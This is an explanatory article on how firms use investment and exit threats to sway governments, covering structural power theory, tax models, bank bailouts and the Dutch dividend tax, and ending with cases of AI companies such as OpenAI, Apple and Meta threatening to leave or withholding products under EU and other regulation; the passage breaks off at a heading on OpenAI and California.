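# Capital strikes and exit threats by AI companies facing regulation

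## How control over investment gives business power over governments

In a capital strike, firms refuse to invest, or threaten to, in order to win policy concessions from a government. In an exit threat, a firm warns that it will leave a jurisdiction, or stop selling there, if the government adopts a policy the firm opposes. Both can work because private firms in a market economy make most of the decisions on which jobs, wages and tax revenue depend. Political scientists call the influence this gives firms over government "structural power", and firms have it whether or not they lobby. The theory dates mostly from the 1970s, and it is unclear how well it fits AI companies, which have threatened to leave places that planned to regulate them and have kept products from users in some of those places.

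### From an investment decision to a change in policy

Firms decide where to invest by estimating profit. Suppose a company expects a new plant to return 12 percent a year at home and 10 percent in a neighbouring country. If a levy lowers the expected return at home to 9 percent, the company will build abroad, even if its managers have no other opinion of the levy. One plant matters little to a national government, but such decisions add up. Hacker and Pierson (2002) point out in *Business Power and Social Policy* that firms do not invest unless they expect a profit, that without investment they produce no goods and create no jobs, and that most citizens live on the wages firms pay.

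*Revising State Theory* (Block 1987) describes two ways the damage then reaches the people in office. A shrinking economy yields less tax revenue and makes it harder for the state to borrow. Voters also turn against a government that presides over unemployment and shortages, even if they do not know which policy discouraged which firm.

In the last step, officials anticipate this sequence and drop or soften the policy before any firm has cancelled anything, so there is no fall in investment to observe where the mechanism works best. *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, stresses that the outcome depends heavily on what officials believe. An official who wrongly expects a reform to drive investment away will still abandon it, and even expert economists may disagree about how a given reform would affect growth.

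### Lindblom: privilege without conspiracy

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, was an unlikely proponent of this argument because he and his colleague Robert Dahl had helped to found pluralism, the theory that public policy emerges from bargaining among many interest groups, none of which dominates. In 1976 the two retracted part of the theory, admitting that they had been wrong to treat business as one more interest group, since its role differed in kind (quoted in Pierson 2015, *Goodbye to Pluralism*).

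Lindblom gave his reasons a year later in *Politics and Markets*. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains that the book begins with the choices a market leaves to managers. Consumers can refuse a finished product, but managers pick the technology, the site, the organisation of work and the size of the investment. Other people's jobs and living standards depend on those choices, so managers in effect perform public functions. A government can forbid a firm to do something but cannot order it to invest, so it has to induce investment with tax breaks, subsidies, roads, research money or tariffs. Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business. An official doesn't need to be "bribed, duped, or pressured" to grant it, and only has to understand how the economy works.

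Blokland's own example is the car factory that Tesla opened in March 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people. The project brought roughly five billion euros of investment and 12,000 initial jobs. The state government, led by social democrats, took on rezoning, permits, access roads, water supply and moving a railway station two kilometres. Local residents and civil society groups still used their rights of participation and appeal, and the factory opened about eight months after Tesla had planned to start production. The case is good evidence that officials were eager to accommodate the company, but weaker evidence that the company had a veto, since German planning law continued to apply and Tesla had to wait.

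Lindblom's 1982 essay "The Market as Prison" considers the reforms that governments never try. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, asks why no party doubles the minimum wage overnight or imposes the strictest environmental rules it can devise, even though some voters would like it. The answer is that the resulting unemployment and capital flight would outweigh any good the reform did. Lindblom described these losses as a punishment, but nobody administers it. Employers who cut staff after the wage rise are each responding to their own costs, and they don't need to coordinate.

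Critics of Lindblom's claim that the market is a prison replied that it must leave governments a lot of room, because policy differs enormously from one market economy to the next and governments have passed plenty of measures over the objections of most businesses. Hacker and Pierson, who report this reply, accept the facts behind it but think structural power can accommodate them if scholars treat it as something that varies. Lindblom had not claimed that business always wins. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books took him to mean that governments can refuse businessmen particular concessions so long as they do not displease them radically, and he thought at the time that business had been slowly losing privileges for decades. But his argument does not explain when the penalty is large enough to stop a reform.

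### Block: why officials protect business confidence

The sociologist Fred Block offered a partial explanation of business power over governments in his 1977 essay "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule". He wrote it for Marxists, many of whom attributed pro-business policy to businessmen who held government office or had influence with officials. Block thought this explanation was incomplete. Socialist and social democratic parties in Europe had governed with few capitalists in office and little funding from business, and most had still avoided strong measures against capital.

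Block instead describes a division of labour. Capitalists pursue their own profits and generally do not know how to preserve the system they profit from. State managers, his term for the people who run the government, have to think about economic and political order because their own positions depend on it. Business confidence, which is investors' expectation that conditions, including policy, will let them earn a profit, connects the two groups. It reflects the general climate (taxes, labour unrest, political stability) as well as the price of labour or the size of a market. When enough investors turn pessimistic, investment falls, so capitalists hold a collective veto even if none of them intends to use it.

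Block illustrates the veto with a composite of several twentieth-century governments, including Salvador Allende's in Chile. A left-of-centre party wins an election on a programme of jobs and redistribution. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government continues with its programme, prices rise because firms try to protect their profits from higher wages. The trade balance worsens, money leaves the country and foreign lenders become reluctant to lend. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. These controls alarm domestic firms, which can no longer set their prices, rely on foreign parts or move assets to safety, so they stop investing. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government is voted out or overthrown in a coup.

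Block acknowledges that hostile newspapers and some plotting usually accompany such episodes, but argues that the outcome does not require them. Chile is an awkward case for showing this because Allende's opponents at home and the United States government both worked actively against him, so nobody can tell from his fall what ordinary investment decisions alone would have done.

Block also describes business confidence as crude, because it recovers when order returns, however brutal the order, and falls in response to reforms that would serve capitalists well in the long run. He therefore has to explain why governments took on far more regulation and spending during the twentieth century. He attributes this mainly to pressure from workers, together with state managers' interest in expanding their own powers. When popular demands are strong, state managers weigh the harm to business confidence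 against the danger of unrest. If they concede, they tend to shape the concession so that it offends investors least. For example, they meet a demand for public education with schools that train the workers employers want.

The largest expansions came in periods when business lost its veto. In a major war, the government controls movements of capital, military orders keep the economy busy whatever private investors think, and a firm that disrupted production would look unpatriotic. In a depression, or in reconstruction after a war, investment is already so low that the threat of losing more has little force, and the public demands action. Business tends to regain its veto as the economy recovers, because there is again investment to lose.

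In Hacker and Pierson's history of the American welfare state, business power depended on which level of government made policy, as well as on the condition of the economy. Before the 1930s, the individual states made most social policy, and their leaders feared that employers would move to a neighbouring state. The Great Depression shifted decisions to the federal government, which firms could not escape so easily, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

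### Structural power, instrumental power and the deliberate strike

Lobbying, donations and campaigns give firms instrumental power, the influence they gain by deliberate political action. Block called these channels icing on the cake, which probably understates their importance. Hacker and Pierson compare structural power to a signal. The prospect of lost investment can deter officials from a policy and keep it off the agenda, but it does not show them which alternative to adopt, and lobbyists do much of their work by influencing that choice. In a study of Chile's 2014 tax reform, Fairfield argues that either kind of power can shape policy, that business influence is more extensive and consistent when both are strong, and that popular mobilisation can counteract them.

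Confusing the two kinds of power leads to misreading the evidence. Pierson reports that researchers have found little sign that donations or lobbying change votes in the US Congress; one large study of lobbying found almost no link between a group's resources and its success. These findings don't show that business is weak, because legislators vote only on proposals that reach the floor. If they choose between two mild versions of a tax because nobody dared to propose a severe one, business can lose the vote and still have most of what it wanted. The absence of a severe proposal isn't enough to show structural power, since such a proposal may never have had any supporters. Researchers also have to establish what the various parties wanted before they adjusted to what seemed possible.

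Lindblom and Block were mainly concerned with investment that falls without anyone meaning to influence policy, whereas a capital strike is deliberate. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) take the Obama administration as their case and argue that scholars have overemphasised donations and lobbying. An automatic fall in investment and a strike may look the same in investment statistics. But while a company loses nothing by cancelling a project that a new tax has made unprofitable, a company on strike holds back a project that would still be profitable and offers to resume it if the policy changes. Officials have some reason to doubt the threat because the company would give up profit by carrying it out.

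The 2008 bank rescues show how firms can use structural power deliberately. The British government wanted its whole banking industry to take in new capital. According to Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, one large bank was able to defeat the plan because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain. Large American banks could not defy their regulators, since their future income depended on the American market.

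The usual terms for such conflicts come from the economist Albert Hirschman. People dissatisfied with a company, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes him as saying that voice runs from "faint grumbling to violent protest". In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) recalled that Montesquieu and Adam Smith had welcomed the exit of movable wealth as a restraint on arbitrary rule and taxation. A firm that threatens to exit combines the two responses, because it objects and officials listen knowing it could leave. How easily it could leave depends partly on politics. Farrell and Newman argue in *Structuring Power* that exit options result from struggles between actors with different interests, which implies that governments can sometimes narrow them, for instance by agreeing on common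 rules.

### Relocation, market withdrawal and product withholding

When a company says it may "leave", it can mean quite different things, and they put pressure on a government in different ways.

Relocation means moving offices, research or data centres, or planned spending on them, to another jurisdiction. Only relocation withholds investment in Lindblom's sense, and the jurisdiction loses jobs and tax revenue as a result. The company can often keep selling to customers in the place it has left, so it need not lose revenue, and its users may notice nothing. But a finished data centre is hard to move, and Hacker and Pierson observe that firms with immobile assets have less structural power. A threat to relocate is therefore more plausible for planned spending than for buildings the company already owns. It is also more plausible within a federation, because capital moves more easily between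 states than between countries.

Market withdrawal means ceasing to sell or offer services in a jurisdiction. A company can do this in a country where it has no staff or buildings, but it then removes no investment or jobs of its own. Its users and business customers lose the service first, and their complaints put pressure on officials. Investment and employment suffer only if customers relied on the service so heavily that their own businesses shrink. The company also loses its sales there, so the threat is expensive to carry out if it depends on that market. Such dependence kept American banks compliant in 2008.

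Product withholding means staying in a market but not offering a particular product or feature there. The company keeps most of its revenue and can hold out longer than if it left the market, while users lose less and have less to complain about. The company's motive is often hard to establish, because it may hold back a feature without any plan to change the law. Its lawyers may not have finished their review, or compliance may cost more than the feature would earn.

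When investment falls across a whole economy, as in Lindblom's chain, voters see no single firm responsible and blame the government. Blame is harder to predict when a company withdraws from a market or withholds a product. If a well-known company switches off a service, its customers know who did it and may be angrier with the company than with the officials who wrote the rule.

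## When the threat of lower investment constrains a government

Neither Lindblom nor Block said how much investment a government would have to fear losing before it gave way, or whether it could redistribute income without losing any. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) separates a weak and a strong version of structural dependence, the thesis that any government in a capitalist economy must protect the interests of those who own capital. The weak version holds only that a government cannot divide income however it likes, because profits cannot stay at zero for long and wages cannot stay below subsistence. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it leaves room for a wide range of policies. The strong version holds that the economy has a single equilibrium division between wages and profits. On this version, if a government tries to raise workers' share of national income above that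 level, owners stop investing and the government has to reverse the policy.

### A tax that leaves investment unchanged

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein came to this question through a course on the Marxist theory of the state, which Przeworski taught at the University of Chicago and Wallerstein attended in 1974. According to Frieden and Przeworski's *General Introduction*, both concluded that the theory rested on a poor understanding of the capitalist economy. In the model from their early joint work, one union represents all workers and chooses the labour share, knowing that firms will then decide how much to invest. Workers spend everything they earn, so all investment comes out of profits. If the union takes too much now, its members will have less later, so it moderates its demands.

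Unlike a union, a government can tax profits differently depending on what owners do with them. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) used a formal model to examine whether a government can steer the economy against the interests of those who own productive wealth. It found that suitable taxes and transfers, once in force, make virtually any distribution of consumption between wage earners and owners compatible with continued private investment. Marxists and neoclassical economists had both said that a government cannot steer the economy against owners' interests.

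A tax on profits that owners do not reinvest can leave their return on investment unchanged. Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent. An owner with €1 million of profit could withdraw it and keep €0.5 million after tax, so investing the whole million means giving up only €0.5 million of spending. If the project returns 10 percent, she has €1.1 million a year later and keeps €0.55 million when she withdraws it. Her yield on the €0.5 million she gave up is 10 percent, the same as she would have earned with no tax. In general, if the tax rate is t and the return before tax is r, her yield is (1 − t)(1 + r) / (1 − t) − 1, which equals r.

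An ordinary 50 percent tax on the project's profit, with no deduction for the investment, would have cut the owner's yield from 10 percent to 5 percent. With the deduction, the government in effect pays half the cost of the project and takes half the proceeds, so her yield stays at 10 percent. A 90 percent rate would also leave the yield at 10 percent, although she could spend only a tenth of what she withdrew. This is why the range of possible distributions is so wide.

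The arithmetic depends on conditions that real tax systems only partly meet. The owner must have other profits to deduct the investment from, or the government must pay her the difference in cash. A company that has never made a profit gains nothing from a deduction. Tax officials also have to distinguish investment from private spending that owners put through the company's books. Coram (1994), in *Structural Dependence*, describes Przeworski and Wallerstein's model as very sensitive to restrictive assumptions. The result also does not carry over directly to regulation. A safety rule that raises running costs may lower r itself, say from 10 percent to 7, and a deduction for investment does not restore it.

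### The cost of announcing the tax

The same tax does reduce investment while owners are waiting for it. Suppose the government announces this year that the 50 percent tax will start next year. The owner can still withdraw her €1 million untaxed, so investing it costs her the full million. Next year the project pays €1.1 million, of which she keeps €0.55 million. She would lose 45 percent of her money, so she withdraws it instead. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that the state may be structurally dependent in this dynamic sense, because a policy that would redistribute income without reducing investment once in place does reduce it while people are waiting for the policy to take effect.

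If the tax rate is t₀ now and investors expect t₁ next year, the yield becomes (1 − t₁)(1 + r) / (1 − t₀) − 1. Small changes in the expected rate have large effects on the yield. For a project that yields 10 percent under a constant rate, an expected rise from 20 to 25 percent cuts the yield to about 3 percent. An expected fall from 50 to 40 percent raises it to 32 percent, because the owner deducts the investment at the higher rate and pays tax on the proceeds at the lower one.

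Economists studying related taxes reached similar results. Korinek and Stiglitz (2009) modelled firms that raise money from shareholders, then grow by reinvesting their earnings, and later pay dividends. In their model, an unexpected, permanent change in the dividend tax had little effect on total investment, while expected or temporary changes altered firms' incentives. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, showed that a tax similar to the one in the example can distort investment more than an ordinary income tax when investors foresee changes in the rate.

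Elected governments can hardly avoid the waiting period. A party campaigns on a tax, wins, drafts a bill and takes it through parliament, and investment may fall for all of that time. Voters feel the loss before they see any benefit. A finance minister can shorten the period by applying the tax from the day of the announcement, but owners will already expect the tax from the party's manifesto. Investment may stay low even after the law passes if owners expect the next government to raise the rate again. In the model, the expected change in the tax deters investment and its level has no effect, which makes Block's idea of business confidence more precise.

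### When capital can move abroad

Coram reports that capital outflows from the thirteen leading industrial countries averaged $52 billion a year in the 1970s and reached $444 billion in 1989. Over roughly the same period, most rich countries cut their corporate tax rates and their top rates of income tax. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found unconvincing the common view that growing outflows explained these cuts. In their analysis, a government with a stable tax on uninvested profits can collect substantial revenue without reducing investment, whether or not capital is mobile. Mobility constrains the government more only when investors expect taxes to rise.

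To see why, suppose the owner could also invest in a foreign project that returns 10 percent and that the foreign government does not tax. Once the 50 percent tax is in force at home, an owner who sends her million abroad first pays €0.5 million, because she has not reinvested the money at home. The rest grows to €0.55 million, the same amount she would have kept by investing at home. Before the tax takes effect, however, she can send the whole million abroad and have €1.1 million a year later. An open border therefore lets her escape the coming tax and still save the money. In a closed economy, she could escape it only by spending the money, and few owners want to spend a company's entire profit in one year.

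This assumes that the government can tax profits as they leave. If a multinational can book its profits in a foreign subsidiary and never declare them at home, its €1 million still grows to €1.1 million abroad after the tax is in force, and home and foreign investment no longer earn the same return.

Coram asked which tax rate would let workers consume the most out of profits when capital can leave. A low rate transfers little to them, while a high one may drive away the capital that produces the profits. The analysis holds wages fixed. If wages can vary, they fall as investment leaves, so a country that loses capital does worse than it does in the model. Coram also repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's complaint that there was very little data on how investors move profits in response to tax rates.

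### What governments did when investment fell

The evidence on how governments behave is better. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, used annual data on sixteen affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984 to test whether low business investment led to lower taxes. Corporate tax burdens fell when investment was low, and fell more in economic crises. Governments also cut personal income taxes in hard times. But the response was relatively small, and Swank concluded that governments had choices. Some may have cut corporate taxes as part of a mix of policies that kept investment up and also served their core voters.

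Such data include the taxes that governments levied but not those they gave up in advance, so the study probably understates the effect of anticipation. Its finding about crises seems to conflict with Block's claim that business loses its veto in a depression, but both could be right. The recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s left most private investment in place, so governments still had a great deal to lose, whereas in the early 1930s investment had already collapsed.

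*The limitations of the structural dependence thesis* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, 2020) tests the strong version on British data from 1892 to 2018. If that version holds, a higher labour share should squeeze profits and reduce investment, raising unemployment until workers lose bargaining power and profits recover. A graph of the labour share against the employment rate should therefore trace clockwise loops around a fairly fixed point. Such loops appear in 87 of the 124 years, but their centre moved far too much over the century for a single equilibrium to explain. In the long run, the labour share was unrelated to employment and rose and fell with the proportion of workers in trade unions, though that correlation does not prove that unions raised the labour share. The overall pattern is roughly what Przeworski and Wallerstein's model would suggest, with a real penalty in the short run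 and considerable freedom over decades.

### Deliberate strikes in the Obama years

Young and colleagues looked for deliberate capital strikes under President Obama. He took office amid intense public anger at the banks, and his party controlled Congress for two years. Yet limits on the size of banks, higher capital requirements and rules making lenders keep more of the risk on their loans were either missing from the 2010 financial reform law or weakened by the regulators carrying it out. Other writers had blamed Obama's caution, the need to get appointments through Congress, or Wall Street's donations. Young and colleagues agree that business influence mattered most, but trace much of that influence to businesses' control over investment.

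In their account, a capital strike can begin without any intent to pressure the government. Firms stopped investing in 2008 because markets had crashed, but once the government wanted them to start again, they could ask for something in return. After officials have been through such a negotiation, a warning about low business confidence or a remark from executives that they are the country's "job creators" may be enough to win concessions.

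A company's motive for withholding investment remains hard to establish. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* cites a technology company whose chief executive said that $181 billion held in an overseas tax haven would not come back "until there's a fair rate". This looks like a strike, since the company had the money and stated its condition for bringing it back. But a firm that expects a tax cut can also gain by waiting for it, even if it doesn't want to influence anyone. Banks were also lobbying throughout the same years, so it is impossible to tell from the weak reforms alone how much of their influence was structural.

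### The Dutch dividend tax

A failed tax cut in the Netherlands shows more clearly what officials believed. *How does business power operate?* (Babic, Huijzer and colleagues, 2022) traces the campaign to abolish the country's 15 percent tax on dividends. Dutch shareholders could already deduct it from their income tax, so only foreign shareholders stood to gain. Shell, Unilever, Philips and AkzoNobel had lobbied for abolition since at least 2007 without success. The Labour Party opposed the idea and sat in most governments of those years, and the one government without Labour was cutting spending after the financial crisis.

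Conditions changed in 2017, when the economy was growing and a centre-right coalition took office. Unilever was also planning to merge its Dutch and British parent companies and choose a single headquarters, which gave it something to offer both governments. In October the coalition announced that it would abolish the tax, although none of its parties had mentioned this in their election platforms. Prime Minister Mark Rutte warned that the Netherlands would otherwise price itself "out of the market" and lose jobs. The state-funded Central Planning Bureau expected no effect on employment, but Rutte replied that its models could hardly capture such an effect.

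Support for the plan in opinion polls fell from 25 percent in November 2017 to 13 percent in September 2018, while its estimated annual cost rose from €1.4 billion to €1.9 billion. In April 2018 the government had to publish internal memos whose existence it had denied. The American Chamber of Commerce, which had lobbied for abolition, withdrew its support. The government kept defending the plan until 5 October, when it emerged that Unilever's shareholders had rejected the move to Rotterdam, partly because the company would have lost its place in London's FTSE 100 share index. Within hours the government said it would reconsider. A few days later it dropped the plan and promised companies other, less contentious tax breaks.

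Babic and colleagues conclude that the government could no longer claim that it had to abolish the tax once Unilever could not move. The case is strong evidence that a belief about investment can sustain a policy for a year against expert advice and public opinion. It is weaker evidence that the country depended on the company, since observers disputed whether the new headquarters would create a measurable number of jobs. Shell still wanted the tax gone in October 2018, and other multinationals could still have threatened to leave. A general fear that companies would leave was evidently not enough to save an unpopular measure once the government could not point to a particular company.

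### Which side needs the other more

Culpepper and Reinke argue that power in the 2008 bank rescues depended on how much each bank needed its home market. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes their account of the negotiations. Hank Paulson, the US treasury secretary, wanted every major bank to take state capital, including the healthy ones, so that the government would not be investing only in the worst. The head of Wells Fargo asked why he was there discussing a bailout of the others. Paulson pointed to the bank regulators and said they would call the next day to declare his bank undercapitalised, and it would then be unable to raise money privately. All the major banks accepted the capital.

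HSBC defeated the British plan by threatening to take the government to court. It could risk this because it had a large base of deposits in other countries. The American plan therefore cost taxpayers less, since the strong banks in effect subsidised the weak ones. The comparison suggests that a company's importance to an economy is a poor guide to its power if the company cannot do without that economy.

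Woll (2016) also compared national rescue schemes and rejected lobbying as the explanation for their differences. She concluded that finance is most powerful when it does nothing collectively, because an industry that fails to organise its own rescue leaves the government to bear the cost. If every large bank in a country depended on the home market and the banks still did not organise, Culpepper and Reinke's reasoning implies that the state could dictate terms, while Woll's implies that it would probably end up paying.

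### Why business often loses

Control over investment alone cannot explain how much influence business has on government, because American firms kept that control while their influence fell and then recovered in the 1960s and 1970s. David Vogel, the best-known critic of the idea that business dominates American politics, pointed out in *The Power of Business in America* (1983) that Congress enacted as many federal consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous seventy-five years, and that business had initiated only a handful of them. The oil industry, once very influential in Washington, lost much of its standing. Vogel put the low point of business influence at the recession of 1974–75, soon after the Arab oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. Companies then organised, and later in the decade more than a hundred groups joined to defeat a bill that would have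 let unions picket an entire building site over a dispute with one employer.

Hacker and Pierson replied to Lindblom's critics that structural power varies, and their reply applies to Vogel as well. Babic and colleagues list what that power varies with, including the cost of moving elsewhere, the state of the economy and what officials believe. Some of Vogel's cases fit this reply well. An emissions standard applies to every car sold in the United States, wherever it was built. Carmakers can't escape the standard by relocating, and leaving the market would mean giving up their American customers. Even so, they sometimes managed to delay enforcement of emissions and fuel economy standards.

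The weakness of this reply is that a theory can explain any outcome if researchers add a new condition each time a prediction fails. To prevent this, Culpepper proposed three requirements, which Babic and colleagues adopt. Researchers should choose cases in which business faced real opposition, specify what makes structural power vary, and measure that power separately from lobbying. The Dutch case easily meets the first requirement but has trouble meeting the third, because Unilever was lobbying while it considered moving. The bank rescues do better on the second, because the share of HSBC's revenue that came from outside Britain was public before the negotiations began.

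## AI companies that threatened to leave or withheld products

HSBC's foreign revenue made its defiance in 2008 believable. When an AI company threatens to leave a market over a new rule, officials likewise have to judge whether it would really go.

### When a threat is credible

A company gains by leaving a market only if C + S is greater than P, where P is its yearly profit there before the rule, C is the yearly cost of complying, and S is the profit it would lose elsewhere if other governments copied the rule. S should include only losses from copying that the company's departure would prevent, so it is zero if other governments would adopt the rule anyway.

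Let q be the probability that the company leaves if the rule stands, L the country's loss if the company leaves, and V the value of the rule. The government gains by yielding only if q × L is greater than V.

A hypothetical company earns €400 million a year in a market. Complying with a new rule would cost it €150 million, and similar rules adopted abroad would cost it another €100 million. Leaving would save it €250 million but lose it €400 million, so a threat to leave would be a bluff. If the rules abroad would cost it €300 million instead, leaving would save €450 million, and officials should take the threat seriously. In this example, officials value the rule at €200 million a year and expect to lose €1 billion if the company leaves. They should keep the rule if the chance of departure is 10 percent, since the expected loss is €100 million, but give way if it is 30 percent, since the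 expected loss is then €300 million. Officials rarely know the company's true figures, so a company can gain from a bluff if it makes them overestimate the chance that it will leave.

If the rule applies only to the company's new assistant, which brings in €40 million of the €400 million, the company can withhold the assistant and keep selling everything else. It would give up €40 million and avoid €150 million in compliance costs. This is profitable even if no other government would ever copy the rule, so officials can be almost certain that the company will do it. But they also have less to fear, because if doing without the assistant costs the country €120 million a year, the government should keep a rule worth €200 million even when q is 100 percent.

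### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high risk. The draft might have put large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in that class. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to this wording after a panel in London on 24 May. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He added that there were technical limits to what was possible, but that the law was not inherently flawed. A week earlier he had asked the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems.

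Altman suggested that legislators could change the definition of a general-purpose AI system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023), and said he had heard that the draft would be pulled back. European politicians took his remarks as a threat. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said that legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies". Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained", quoted in DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave.

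The threat was hard to believe from the start. In The Decoder's view, OpenAI had never intended to hand so large a market to Google. That spring, ChatGPT was briefly unavailable in Italy because of a data protection dispute, and OpenAI made concessions to restore it. A company that makes concessions to return to one member state is unlikely to leave all twenty-seven. Altman's statement can also be read more mildly, because he said OpenAI would stop if it could not comply, which is different from stopping because compliance would be expensive.

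The law the EU adopted in 2024 gave general-purpose models their own set of duties and did not class them as high risk by default, which was close to what OpenAI had asked for. But OpenAI had been arguing that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high risk before Altman spoke in London, and other companies and some national governments also wanted lighter rules for such models. The result is therefore better evidence of instrumental power than of a successful exit threat.

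### Apple and Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it that autumn. Apple never threatened to leave the EU. The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and act inside other apps, competing assistants must be able to do so too, provided the user consents.

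Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* argues that the regulators' "extreme interpretation" would let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing supervision. Security researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants safe access to the same functions. It wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

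The Commission disputed almost all of this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents a company from introducing a new product. He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied every other assistant an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that he compared the request to asking a police officer for permission to speed. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports another official's argument that a delay would have let Apple entrench its own service for at least two years before others could compete. The same official complained that Apple had offered a general idea with few details. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens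 Over New AI-Powered Siri* adds that Apple had proposed the intermediary the previous November but had not built it, and wanted approval before starting.

Apple and the Commission both say that Apple wanted to launch first and open its system to rivals later, and that the Commission would not allow the delay. They disagree about whether Apple could have done both at once, which outsiders can't determine without seeing the software.

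Apple is withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offering it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the DMA does not treat as gatekeepers (Lefebvre 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* objects that the Mac is already fairly open and runs outside AI assistants despite the same risks, so Apple's alarm about security "rings a little hollow". This is a fair objection to the security argument on its own. But the pattern is also what one would expect of a company avoiding a legal duty, because Apple held the product back only where the duty applies and on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone to run it.

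Apple gives up very little by withholding Siri AI in the EU. The assistant comes free with the operating system, so Apple loses no direct sales. It still sells iPhones there and loses money only if customers buy fewer of them or switch to Android phones with better assistants. That cost may be growing. In October Apple introduced the HomeView, a tablet with a speaker, but did not offer it in the EU, as Schwuchow (2026) reported in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. Google has meanwhile changed Android in ways that led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how it could comply, so a rival may reach European users first.

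Many users blamed the Commission. Officials received hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of denying Europeans new technology, according to MacRumors, though that is a small number in a union of some 450 million people. Others blamed Apple. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman suspects Apple is counting on its customers' frustration to change the Commission's position, but notes that Apple has not confirmed this. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, has denied that the delay is meant to punish anyone, according to Gadget Hacks.

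By late autumn neither side had publicly given way. Apple's chief executive Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen had spoken on 30 June but announced no result. In October Apple replaced its complaint that regulators refused to engage with a line about working "constructively" with the EU. Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in early November, when mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) described the talks as going better than Apple's small print suggested. The site guesses that the assistant will arrive in spring 2027, and suspects that Apple used the EU as an excuse for an unfinished product that did not yet support many languages. A spring launch would be consistent with that suspicion, but also with a negotiated settlement. The terms of access for rival assistants would be more informative than the launch date, since they would show whether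 Apple had obtained the interval it wanted.

### The case that withholding reflects legal risk

Companies say they hold products back because releasing them would or might be unlawful. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. A company that releases a feature before settling whether it is lawful therefore risks far more than it could earn from that feature in one region, and its lawyers would advise waiting even if nobody at the company wanted to influence the law. Apple's refusal to build the Trusted System Agent before it had approval also fits this explanation, because regulators might have rejected the finished software.

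In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was with data protection law, particularly whether it could train models on what Europeans had posted on its platforms. When Meta released the models that September, their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU.

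Legal caution can also turn into bargaining, as falling investment did in the Obama years. A company might hold back a feature on its lawyers' advice, then find that the delay helps it in negotiations. Its later conduct is some evidence of its motive. If it releases the product once regulators have clarified the rule without changing it, legal risk is the likelier explanation. The company is probably bargaining if it could comply at modest cost but still waits for the rule to change.

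### Meta's news blocks

Meta has twice carried out a threat to block news, with different results. The first time was in February 2021, when Australia was about to pass a law that would make large platforms pay publishers for news. Facebook, as the company was then called, blocked news for its Australian users. It lifted the block about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments. One of them required ministers to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Facebook then signed such deals.

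Canada passed a comparable law in June 2023. Meta began blocking news there in August. Canada kept the law, and the block was still in place two years later. Google, which had also threatened to remove news, agreed to pay Canadian publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

Meta's threat was credible in both Australia and Canada, because news brought it little revenue and a payment scheme that worked in one country would probably spread to others. Australia's parliament had not yet passed the bill, so ministers could easily offer changes. Canada's law had already passed, and the government could still collect from Google. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two cases, but it suggests that a company gains more by acting while a bill can still be amended.

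### OpenAI and California

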